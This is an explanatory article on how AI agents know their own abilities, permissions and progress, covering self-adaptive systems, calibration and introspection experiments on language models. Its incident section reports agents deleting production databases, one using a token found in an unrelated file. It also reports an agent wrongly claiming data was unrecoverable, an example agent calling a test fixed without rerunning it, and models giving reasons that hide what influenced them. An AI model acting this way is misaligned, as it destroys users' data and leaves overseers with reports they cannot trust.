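# Explicit self-models and emergent self-knowledge in AI agents

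## What an agent can know about itself, and where that knowledge sits

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most agents in use in 2026 are built around a large language model. An agent needs information about itself as well as its task, such as which tools it has, what its operators permit, and how often it succeeds at a given kind of work. Engineers can supply this information in an explicit self-model, a separate record that the surrounding software updates as the agent runs. Without one, the agent depends on emergent self-knowledge, which is whatever the underlying model learned about itself through training. Most agents use some of each.

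### A database migration

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to migrate a database, changing the structure of its tables while keeping their contents. The agent needs to know five things about itself, each of which agents have already got wrong: what it is (which model, running in which program, connected to which database), what it can do, what it is allowed to do, what it has done so far, and how likely it is to succeed.

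In late July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a developer's personal web project. The database tool, Prisma, plans migrations by replaying a project's history of changes in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes at the start of every run. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that some hosting providers make developers enter the scratch copy's address by hand. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, the agent entered the live database's address instead, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent direct access and permission to run commands unattended. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) recounts that within minutes the agent stopped to check for damage, then reported that it had destroyed the database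 and was at fault. The report was accurate, but before the command ran, the agent had lacked a basic fact about its own situation, that its connection led to the production database.

A year earlier, an agent lacked a fact about its own abilities. The agent, on Replit, a platform for building software by prompting, deleted user Jason Lemkin's production database and then told him it could not be recovered. LatestLY reproduces posts in which Lemkin first repeats that claim and then reports that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. This separation does not correct the agent's beliefs about itself, but it makes them matter less.

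An agent can tell from a working access token that it is able to do something, but not whether anyone meant it to. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a live database volume and its backups at the company PocketOS, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) relays the founder's account.

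Errors about progress are harder to notice. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, give an illustrative example of an agent repairing a failing test. It edits a file, sees a different failure, edits again, and brings back the original bug by overwriting part of its first edit. It then reports the test as fixed without rerunning it. A judge looking at each step separately might well find them all reasonable. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting coding tasks, and every model tested overestimated it.

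### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict what comes next in text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and retains nothing of the exchange. For one call to build on the last, its prompt has to contain whatever it needs from the earlier exchange.

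A model alone can output a request to run a command, but it can't run the command. The harness, the program around the model, executes the command, captures the output and calls the model again with that output added to the prompt. It also stores state, supplies tools and controls what the model receives at each step. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the model and harness together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the harness, which handles execution, from the scaffolding, which covers the prompt, the tool descriptions and the choice of what to carry forward. It also records a broader use of "harness" to mean everything except the model, which is more convenient for this subject.

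Because of this division of labour, "the agent knows" is an ambiguous phrase. During the migration, information about the agent may be in the weights, in the context (the text the model receives on the present call), in the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing that text), or in files and tables that the harness keeps and the model never receives. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness that holds all of its state in a version-control system, states, "What an agent's model sees is not its state." *Agent libOS* (2026) gives each running agent a record of its identity, status, tools, capabilities, budget and authority for the current task. The harness uses this record to compute the smaller set of actions that it shows to the model. The system may therefore hold information that the model lacks. The model's activations can also carry a signal that an answer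 is unreliable without any other part of the system receiving it.

### The two definitions

An explicit self-model is a separate, readable record of a system's own abilities, condition and permissions that the system consults while running. A log that engineers read after an accident does not qualify, because it plays no part in what the agent does. A self-model is maintained if something updates it during operation from measurements or outcomes, and unmaintained if somebody wrote it once and never updated it.

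*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) gives the fullest recent specification of an explicit self-model, though it is a design proposal without an implementation. The self-model is persistent, versioned and linked to evidence. Its eleven fields include scope, capability estimates, the limits of the agent's knowledge, current task state, and available tools and authority. The agent queries it before acting and changes it afterwards only on evidence with a traceable origin. External services write the authoritative entries, which the language model may interpret and summarise. Identity and permissions come from signed files, task state from the scheduler, tool availability from a registry, and capability estimates from benchmark results and task outcomes.

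Engineers of self-adaptive systems have built explicit self-models for two decades, usually around the MAPE-K loop, in which software monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge. Language-model agents mostly lack them. In their survey, Upreti and colleagues describe the self-model in current agents as fragmentary. Information about the agent and its surroundings is scattered across prompts, weights, document stores, tools and controller code, which makes it hard to inspect and update.

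A maintained record can be simple. As Madden describes it, Prisma's next version puts a marker in every database that records which version of the schema the database satisfies. Each migration declares the version it starts from, and if the marker shows a different one, the migration stops before changing anything. Madden leads Prisma's engineering and is recommending his own product, but the mechanism is easy to follow, and he concedes its limit. A process with the raw credentials can change the database without going through Prisma. The record is then wrong, and Prisma doesn't detect the mismatch until its next check.

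Emergent self-knowledge is what a trained model can report or use about itself even though nobody built a component to store it. Developers may intend some of this knowledge, for instance when they train a model to give its own name correctly. It is still emergent, because no separate part of the system stores the name and nobody can correct it by editing a file.

Self-knowledge in the broad sense covers several abilities, and an agent can have one without another. *Self-Awareness*, a proposal written at OpenAI in July 2022 and posted later, distinguishes three. Self-knowledge in the narrow sense is knowing facts about the model that bears a given name. Introspection is getting some of those facts directly from one's own internal states, without inferring them from training text or observed behaviour. Self-location is applying the facts to oneself. The proposal imagines OracleBot, a text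 predictor that has read a great deal about OracleBot and can even predict what researchers will find inside it, but doesn't recognise that it is OracleBot. Learning what OracleBot ought to do doesn't change its behaviour. HelperBot is the opposite case: it does what it believes HelperBot should do but cannot introspect at all. *Taken out of context* (2023) illustrates the lack of self-location with a man who knows some facts about Brad Pitt but doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a coding agent could write accurately about how agents confuse test databases with live ones and still make that mistake in the same session.

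A model's weights are fixed after training, so they cannot contain facts that arose later, such as today's credential, the remaining budget or the command that ran ten minutes ago. These have to be in its context. A record can hold only the kinds of facts its designers provided fields for, whereas a model can produce some estimate of its chances on a task that nobody foresaw.

None of these terms implies experience, so saying that an agent knows its budget is a claim about information and its use. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "situational awareness" for a model's ability to pick out and use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. It warns against confusing this with awareness in philosophy or psychology, since behavioural tests can settle whether a model has it. Yang defines self-awareness as a set of testable functions and says they do not establish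 sentience. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that functional capacities such as monitoring one's own performance can in principle exist without consciousness, and that most animals score poorly on them but are plausibly sentient.

### Four tests, and some awkward cases

An explicit, maintained self-model differs from emergent self-knowledge in where the information is, what updates it, who can read it, and who may write it. Yang's design and a bare trained model are opposites in all four respects, and other common arrangements fall between them.

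| Item | Location | Source of updates | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's self-model | Store outside the model | Scheduler, registry, test and task outcomes | The agent and its operators | External services |
| Knowledge from training | Weights | Further training | Nobody directly; questions and probes give indirect access | Whoever trains the model |
| System prompt with name and tools | Text in the harness | A developer's edit | Model and developer | Developer |
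| Notes file | Disk | The model, as it works | Model and developer | The model |
| Probe on activations | Activations, then the probe's output | Each call to the model | Whoever has access to the activations | Nobody directly |

The system prompt is the text that the harness places before the user's request. It often states the model's name and lists its tools, so it is an explicit self-description, and the model reads it on every call. A hand-written prompt is only as current as its last edit. If an administrator revokes the agent's write access in the middle of the migration, the prompt still lists the write tool. The harness can fix this by rebuilding the list from a live registry before each call, which makes the list part of a maintained self-model. Its wording and position can stay the same, so one has to look at the code that produces the prompt to know which kind it is.

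Many coding agents keep a notes file recording what they have done and what remains. The file sits outside the model, changes as the work proceeds, and can be read by a person, an advantage that van Duijn and colleagues stress for any knowledge that moves out of the weights and into files. But the model writes the entries, so each one is a self-report. Anthropic illustrates the gap between report and outcome with a flight-booking agent that ends its run by writing "Your flight has been booked." The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. If the agent in the example of Upreti and colleagues had entered "test fixed" in its notes, the next session would have read an unchecked belief as an established fact, and the file would have made the error last longer. A harness can prevent this by accepting such an entry only from the test runner.

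Notes raise a second difficulty when they concern what an agent is permitted to do. In *Agentao* (2026), a design for a harness that enforces policies, long-term memory is meant to give an agent continuity "without silently expanding the model's authority". *Agent libOS* applies a similar rule to the templates it uses to start agents. A template declares the capabilities it needs so that the host can review them, but declaring a capability does not grant it. Likewise, a note that the agent may reset the database should not give it permission to do so.

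The hardest case is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to answer correctly. The information is emergent, since no engineer put it there, but the probe turns it into an explicit number that a program can log, display or act on. The model ordinarily has no access to that number. If the harness runs the probe at every step, stores the result and stops the migration when the result falls below some level, the system maintains an explicit record whose content comes from inside the model.

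A probe can mislead because the classifier may be computing the answer itself instead of finding it in the network's activations. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss the best-known example, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers recovered the whole board from its activations, but they used a nonlinear probe, which might have worked out the board itself. Later work recovered the board with a linear probe, which can compute much less, once the squares were coded as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When the researchers edited the activations along the directions the probe had found, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information, and the same kind of test applies to probes for self-knowledge. Similarly, for a self-report to count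 as introspection, it has to be accurate and the state it describes has to have caused it.

The distinction between explicit and emergent self-knowledge has several dimensions, and an item can be explicit on one and emergent on another. Where the information is stored determines whether anyone can inspect it, what updates it determines how stale it can get, and who writes it determines how far an error by the model can spread. Items usually differ within a single agent too. In the July migration, the agent's permissions were in the database's access settings and its progress was in the running transcript, while any estimate of its chances of success existed only in the model, if at all. It is therefore better to examine each item separately than to ask whether such an agent has a self-model.

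### Measuring what an agent knows about its chances

An agent's estimates of its own success are the easiest form of self-knowledge to score, because they can be checked against the outcome. Its in-advance confidence is the probability of success it states before attempting a task. For example, an agent might state this probability for each of ten migrations and then carry them all out.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Actual success rate |
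|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Average 0.78 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. A calibrated agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks it rates at 0.9, but this one succeeds on two thirds of them. Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the average success rate, when that difference is positive. Here the average prediction is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.78 and the success rate is 0.50, so overconfidence is 0.28.

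Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) applies it to question answering, where it is the probability that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random error. Pairing every success with every failure among the ten migrations gives 25 pairs. In 12 of them the success had the higher confidence (0.9 against 0.6), in 2 the failure did, and the other 11 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

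The two measures can change independently because the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, while calibration depends on their size. Subtracting 0.28 from every estimate, so that the agent states 0.62 and 0.32, reduces overconfidence to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.70, since every pair keeps its order. If the agent instead states 0.5 for all ten tasks, its overconfidence is again zero and its calibration on this set is perfect, but every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the estimates are useless for deciding which migration to check by hand. An agent that gave 0.99 to each of the five successes and 0.98 to each of the five failures would have a perfect AUROC and an overconfidence of 0.485.

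Which measure matters depends on what the estimate is for. A team with time to review only three of ten migrations needs the riskiest ranked first, and discrimination is enough for that. A fixed rule, such as handing over every task with a stated chance of success below 0.5, needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. With the original estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, the rule applies to no tasks. If the harness replaces them with its recorded success rates of 0.67 and 0.25, the rule applies to four tasks, three of which would have failed.

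Discrimination and calibration are also separate in coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents' estimates before doing the work distinguished success from failure better than their ordinary estimates afterwards, but an adversarial prompt produced the best calibration.

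## How engineered systems maintain a model of themselves

Engineers have built explicit self-models into cloud services, spacecraft and robots to keep them working after a fault or a change in demand. *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, 2020) divides such a system into a managed system, which does the work that users want, and a managing system, which monitors and reconfigures it. In Weyns's example, a health service calls outside providers to analyse patients' vital signs and order drugs. Its designers can't know in advance how often each provider will fail or what it will charge, so the managing system measures both during operation and chooses providers accordingly.

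### The MAPE-K loop

The usual design for a managing system comes from IBM. In 2001 the company warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair, and proposed systems that would manage themselves towards goals set by administrators. It called this autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described the basic unit of such a system as an "autonomic manager" attached to a managed element such as a printer, a database or a large application.

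The manager repeats four steps. It monitors the element and its surroundings by collecting measurements such as response times and error counts. It analyses these measurements to determine whether the element is meeting its goals and, if not, what could be changed. It plans the change, then executes it through whatever controls the element offers. All four steps read from and write to a shared store of knowledge, the K in MAPE-K. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) identifies this store with the models that the managing system maintains during operation, so the store is an explicit self-model.

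Kephart and Chess illustrate the loop with an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnosis component then uses the log files and a record of which modules depend on which others to infer that one of the three caused all the errors. Without the dependency record, it could not have ranked the three as possible causes. It sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the faulty module.

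In this design, people still set the goals and deal with faults for which the system finds no known patch. Kephart and Chess expected automation to reduce human error overall but to magnify the consequences of any mistake in a goal, because the system would pursue the mistaken goal through many small decisions that are hard to trace back.

### A server that slows down

Suppose a server can handle μ = 100 requests a second and receives λ = 80. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed processing times, the mean response time is T = 1/(μ − λ) = 1/(100 − 80) = 0.05 seconds, which is within the operators' limit of 0.1 seconds. A fault then cuts the server's rate by 15%, to 85 requests a second, and the mean response time quadruples to 1/(85 − 80) = 0.2 seconds.

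The monitor measures the arrival rate and response time, and the loop can rearrange the formula to estimate the server's rate as μ = λ + 1/T = 80 + 5 = 85. With this number in the model, the analysis step finds that the limit is exceeded and compares remedies. Sending half the requests to a second, healthy server would bring the mean response times to 1/(85 − 40) = 0.022 seconds on the old machine and 1/(100 − 40) = 0.017 seconds on the new one, so the loop adds the server. If the model still held the old rate of 100, it would predict a response time of 0.05 seconds and the loop would do nothing.

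A simple alarm on response time would also have caught this fault, but the model becomes more useful when the loop has to predict the effect of an action. Suppose there is no spare server and the only remedy is to turn requests away. Keeping response time within 0.1 seconds requires a gap of at least 10 between μ and λ, so the damaged server can accept 75 requests a second and the loop should reject 5. A loop using the old rate would calculate that the server can accept 90, which is more than it can process, and the queue would grow without limit if demand rose that far.

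### Keeping model and system connected

Software engineers have long drawn models of programs while designing them. "Models at run time" extends this practice to models that a system keeps and uses while it operates. *Models@run.time*, by Bencomo, Götz and Song, gives the standard definition from 2009, in which a run-time model is a "causally connected self-representation of the associated system" that emphasises the system's structure, behaviour or goals. The idea of causal connection comes from Pattie Maes's work on programs that represent themselves, and it means that a change in the system changes the model and vice versa. For example, when a server slows down, the rate recorded in the model drops from 100 to 85, and when the recorded number of servers is changed from one to two, a second machine starts.

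Many things called models fail this requirement. A monitoring dashboard shows the system's state, but editing the dashboard doesn't change the system. A configuration file determines how the system starts, but it doesn't change when a component breaks. Bencomo and colleagues reviewed 95 papers from the field's workshop series and excluded 15, partly because several early ones concerned executable models that weren't necessarily linked to a running system.

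*RaM* (Bencomo and Paucar, 2019) demonstrates a two-way link between a networking system and its model of itself. The system uses Bayesian inference to update the model from monitoring data, and changes in the model reconfigure the network so that it better meets its service agreements.

Either link can break. For example, if the cloud provider has no machine available, the command to start a second server fails. If the loop records two servers because it issued the command, it will predict a response time of about 0.02 seconds while users wait 0.2 seconds. An agent makes the same error when it notes that a test is fixed but nobody has rerun it. To avoid this error, the loop has to measure the results of its actions before recording them.

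### Livingstone on Deep Space One

Repairing a distant spacecraft from the ground is slow, so spacecraft are a natural use for self-models. Livingstone, a diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center, has a model of the spacecraft's hardware. Engineers list each component's possible modes, such as open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed for a valve, and specify how the component behaves in each. Livingstone uses this model and the commands sent so far to predict what the sensors should read. When the readings differ, it searches for a likely set of faults that explains them. *A Model Based Approach to Reactive Self Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) reports that the same model and reasoning engine are also used to recover from faults and avoid further ones.

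In a simplified example, the spacecraft commands a fuel valve to open, but the flow sensor reads zero. If the probability of a stuck valve is 0.001 and the probability of a failed sensor is 0.002, a failed sensor is the more likely explanation. Then an accelerometer detects no thrust from the engine. A stuck valve would explain both readings, but the sensor explanation now requires both sensors to have failed. If the accelerometer fails independently with the same probability as the flow sensor, the probability of both failing is 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004. A stuck valve is now 250 times as likely as two failed sensors, so the spacecraft can switch to a backup.

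The first Livingstone tracked a single hypothesis, so an early mistake, such as blaming the flow sensor, could persist. Its successor, Livingstone 2, tracks several hypotheses and, according to Tech Briefs, can revise past diagnoses when more observations arrive.

In a simulation, Livingstone worked with a planning program and a program that carried out the plans to steer a spacecraft into orbit around Saturn within a one-hour window, despite half a dozen or more failures. Some were unanticipated bugs in the simulator. NASA then combined the three programs as Remote Agent and tested it aboard the spacecraft Deep Space 1 from 17 to 21 May 1999, the dates given in *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*.

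Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for nearly a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure. On the second morning it failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reported that the component that issues commands had stopped while other parts of Remote Agent kept running, and that the experiment's team detected the problem. Kurien and Rajan describe Remote Agent as using models of the system it controls and the environment it is in. This fault was in neither of those, but in Remote Agent's own software. The experiment resumed, and JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced its success in June. The flight is good evidence that model-based diagnosis can run aboard a real spacecraft, but a simulated fault is an easier test than an unplanned one.

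### A robot that learned its own shape

Engineers wrote Livingstone's model by hand. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a robot that inferred its own structure. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and sensors for body tilt, but its software started without a description of how the parts fitted together.

The software moved the joints and recorded how the body tilted. It then generated a set of candidate models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way. Quite different bodies can fit a few measurements, so the software searched for the movement on which the candidates' predictions differed most. If one candidate predicts that bending a certain joint will tip the body to the left and another predicts a tip to the right, performing that movement gives evidence against at least one of them. The software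 performed the movement it had chosen and used the result to improve the candidates.

After 16 rounds, the software took the best candidate model and searched in simulation for a way to move forward, which the physical robot then used. The researchers next removed part of a leg. The software resumed its test movements, revised the model to fit the damaged body, and found a different gait. The physical robot needed only a few test movements because most of the search took place in simulation.

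The robot learned its self-model, but the model was still explicit because it was a separate simulated body. The researchers could inspect it and compare it with the real one, and the robot used it to search for a gait. Emergent self-knowledge is also learned, but it has no separate record of this kind. The researchers still supplied the robot's physics simulator and determined what kinds of bodies a candidate model could describe, including ones with a shortened leg.

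### What companies deploy

Industrial systems are mostly much simpler. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 184 software practitioners between late 2020 and July 2022, 100 of whom had worked with a self-adaptive system. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so this share is weak evidence of how common such systems are, but the descriptions of what people had built are informative.

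| Aspect | Most frequent answers (number of mentions) |
|---|---|
| Kind of adaptation | Auto-scaling (33), auto-tuning (28), monitoring and analysis only (22) |
| Method of analysis | Data analysis (18), comparison with a threshold (16), machine learning (12) |
| Degree of automation | Mixed (47), semi-automated (31), fully automated (19) |
| Grounds for trust | Extensive testing (58), run-time monitoring and alerts (27), human supervision (22) |

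Auto-scaling adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes. In one system from the survey, a program whose entire self-model is the length of a job queue checks the queue every five seconds, adding machines if any jobs are waiting and removing them if none are. Only one participant mentioned reasoning over a structured body of knowledge, the approach closest to Livingstone's. Three participants chose "other" for the degree of automation, and one of them described a system as "fully-automated till first incident."

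The survey is good evidence that simple, maintained records are useful in practice, since participants reported lower costs, fewer outages and less work for operators. It offers little support for elaborate self-models, which few participants appear to have tried. It also predates the widespread use of language-model agents.

### What verification at run time can guarantee

Formal verification was far more prominent in research than in the companies surveyed. In model checking, a technique from the 1980s, a program checks whether a formal model of a system satisfies a stated property. A managing system can repeat this check during operation, using current measurements, and reject a failing configuration before adopting it. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes one such technique, which detects harmful reconfigurations.

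Many of these checks compute probabilities. Suppose that in a version of Weyns's health service, every request goes to an analysis provider that fails 1% of the time, and 20% of requests continue to a drug provider that fails 5% of the time. The probability that a request succeeds is 0.99 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.980, so about 2.0% of requests fail, which would meet a limit of 2.5%.

The failure rates change, so the system has to keep estimating them. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) describes work that uses a Bayesian estimator for this. If the 5% estimate is based on 100 earlier calls and 12 of the next 40 calls fail, the new estimate is (5 + 12)/(100 + 40) = 12.1%, which raises the computed failure rate for the whole service to 3.4%. The managing system then looks for another drug provider and finds that one with a failure rate of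 6% would bring the total down to 2.2%.

The calculation is exact for the model, but the model may not match the running service. If the first drug provider has deteriorated to the 30% failure rate of its latest 40 calls, the service is failing 6.9% of the time, twice the rate the model checker computed. *ActivFORMS* (2019) likewise bases its guarantees for quality goals on data the system collects during operation. Such guarantees hold only if the model has the right structure and the estimates are close to the true values. They still prevent the system from choosing a configuration that its own data show to be unacceptable.

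Industry hardly uses these methods. In the survey by Weyns and colleagues, verification came up three times among 152 mentions of ways to establish trust, and one of those three referred to checks by people in an operations team.

### How these self-models fail, and the remedies

A model drifts when it does not keep up with changes in the system. *Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning* (Xiang, 2025) lists changes in workload, new hardware and software updates as causes. *SDVDiag* (2025), a platform for diagnosing faults in connected vehicles, relies on models of which events cause which others. According to its description, even minor changes to the system can quickly degrade these models' results.

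Constant updating doesn't fully solve the problem, because each estimate needs enough data. Suppose the managing system for the slow server estimates its rate with a ten-minute moving average. After the fault, the average falls gradually from 100 towards 85. It takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds to reach 90, where the predicted response time crosses the limit. A one-minute average reaches 90 in 40 seconds, but a brief run of unusually slow requests could cause the system to add an unnecessary server.

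The trade-off is worse for neural network models. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), which deals with 3D printing and related manufacturing, points out that retraining at every step takes a lot of computation and can make the network overfit to recent data or lose what it learned earlier. It therefore updates the network only when a separate test detects drift, and validates the new model before letting it control anything. Xiang's method divides a program's possible configurations into regions, each with its own model, so a change confined to one region requires updating only that region's model. On eight software systems, it adapted to drift with up to twice the accuracy of existing methods.

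Some faults cannot be expressed in a system's model of itself. Livingstone could diagnose a stuck valve because an engineer had listed that mode, but its hardware model had no entry for a stalled component of Remote Agent. An unforeseen cause does less harm if its effects resemble those of a listed fault, which may be how Livingstone coped with the simulator's bugs. Designers can also add an "unknown" mode that is compatible with any behaviour, so that the system can conclude that a component is broken and stop relying on it without identifying the fault. A system that learns its own structure, as the four-legged robot did, can cover still more faults. If all of this fails, the system can still alert a person, as Kephart and Chess proposed.

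Faulty sensors are more dangerous because the loop writes their errors into the model. Suppose the request counter on a healthy server misses a quarter of the traffic and reports 60 requests a second instead of 80. The response time is a normal 0.05 seconds, so the loop computes μ = 60 + 20 = 80 and records that the server has lost a fifth of its speed. The model is now wrong, even though it matches the measurements perfectly. Livingstone's approach is a good defence because it models the sensors as components that can fail. An independent reading then helps to distinguish a broken sensor from a broken machine.

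In *PANCS*, Edrisi, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) tested a related defence on a simulated warehouse robot with faulty sensors, worn motors and moving obstacles. Its controller follows the MAPE-K design, predicts the robot's behaviour a short way ahead, and learns to correct differences between its model and the robot. In simulation, this controller did significantly better than those that react only after something has gone wrong.

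Finally, somebody has to build and maintain the model. Participants in the industrial survey cited tuning and debugging as a difficulty 19 times, and a lack of skills or experience 14 times. Richer models take more work to build and run. Edrisi and colleagues note that some robot controllers keep a numerical model of how well each goal is being met, which takes a lot of work to define and is slow to evaluate. One of these controllers, Captain, takes measurements only every two seconds so that its calculations can finish in time, which limits its use where conditions change quickly.

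Engineers reduce the work these models require mainly through reuse and better tools. In the survey, 71 of the 100 practitioners with experience of self-adaptive systems reused earlier solutions at least sometimes. Livingstone 2 came with a graphical editor and a compiler for models written in a Java-like language. *SDVDiag* automatically records operating data and suggests labels, which engineers use to retrain its models after a change. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews proposals to place language models inside the MAPE-K loop. In some of these, the language model drafts the self-model from a plain description of the system.

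## Whether language models can report their own internal states

An engineer can check a managing system's record of its server by measuring the server. A language model keeps no such record of its own state, so people usually ask it. A fluent answer is weak evidence of that state, because models learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe their thoughts, doubts and intentions. A model can therefore describe an inner state plausibly whether or not it has it.

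Models' explanations of their choices can leave out what influenced those choices. In one experiment that van Duijn and colleagues recount, every example question in the prompt had its correct answer in the first position. The models followed the pattern but generally gave other reasons for their choices. In another, models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. In classic psychology experiments, people also confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

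### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a self-report must meet to count as introspective, including accuracy, grounding and internality. Accuracy requires that the description be true. A model fails this condition when it claims knowledge it lacks or describes a method of calculation that its network did not use. Grounding requires that the state described caused the description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but ungrounded if it learned the phrase in training and never inspected its own architecture. Internality requires that the influence run inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model fails this condition if it reads its own strange answers from earlier in a conversation and concludes that someone has tricked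 it into ignoring its safety training, since any other reader could reach the same conclusion.

The remaining condition, which Lindsey calls metacognitive representation, is that the model must represent the fact that it has a thought before or while it reports the thought. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to output "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and the stimulation supplies the next word. The answer is true and has an internal cause, but it fails the condition because nothing in the model registered a thought about love until the word came out.

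A related idea from philosophy is privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel but others have to infer from your behaviour. Song and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test for AI systems, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The test rules out some apparent successes. After writing a sentence, one model correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Song and colleagues showed that such answers follow the style of the sentence, which anyone can read, and not the setting itself.

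### Injecting a concept

To test a self-report, researchers need to know the true internal state. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solved this by creating the state, a technique called concept injection. For the word "bread", it works as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer of the network, just before it starts to answer.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector, v, that represents bread and leaves out what all such requests have in common.
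3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers may inject thoughts into the model's network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. While the model answers, add the vector at the same layer, so that the activations h become h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection.
5. Ask the same question in control trials, with nothing added.

Lindsey ran this test with 50 randomly chosen words on nine Claude models. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing a thought before it wrote the injected word, named the right concept, and remained coherent. With injection at the best strength and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the nine models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials.

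Lucky guessing cannot explain these results, because the model had to pick the right word out of thousands. The model also had to report noticing the injected thought before writing the word, so that it could not rely on reading its own output. In one trial that failed this requirement, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought, which it could have inferred from what it had written.

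In most trials the model did not detect the injected concept. Sometimes the concept still affected the answer, as when a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections kept the model from answering the question. With "vegetables", it instead stated that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. The first was that the vectors might make the model more likely to say yes to any question, but injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer was no did not produce more yes answers. The second was that a vector for bread might make the model more likely to mention bread, and "I detect a thought about bread" could be the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, which gave it another way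 to mention bread. The success rate was 18% in 50 trials, about the same as before.

### Recognising words the model did not choose

A second experiment tested whether models consult their internal states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but then inserted a random word such as "bread" as the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually replied that it was an accident.

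Lindsey then repeated the trial but injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the inserted answer. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own much more often. Neither injecting an unrelated word nor injecting "bread" after the inserted answer had this effect. The model was therefore checking the word against its earlier activations, which contain something like an intention to say a particular word.

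This is good evidence of grounding, because changing the earlier state changed the report. The report was still wrong, because the model had not intended to output "bread" and, after accepting the word, made up a reason for having thought of it. One answer can combine a claim that depends on the internal state with an invented explanation.

Lindsey regards only two parts of a successful report as verified, that the model detected something and what the concept was. Opus 4.1 also described one injection as "overly intense" and reported emotional reactions to other injections, but the experiments cannot verify these claims. The experiments also give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. The prefill effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. This suggests several narrow mechanisms rather than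 one general ability to introspect.

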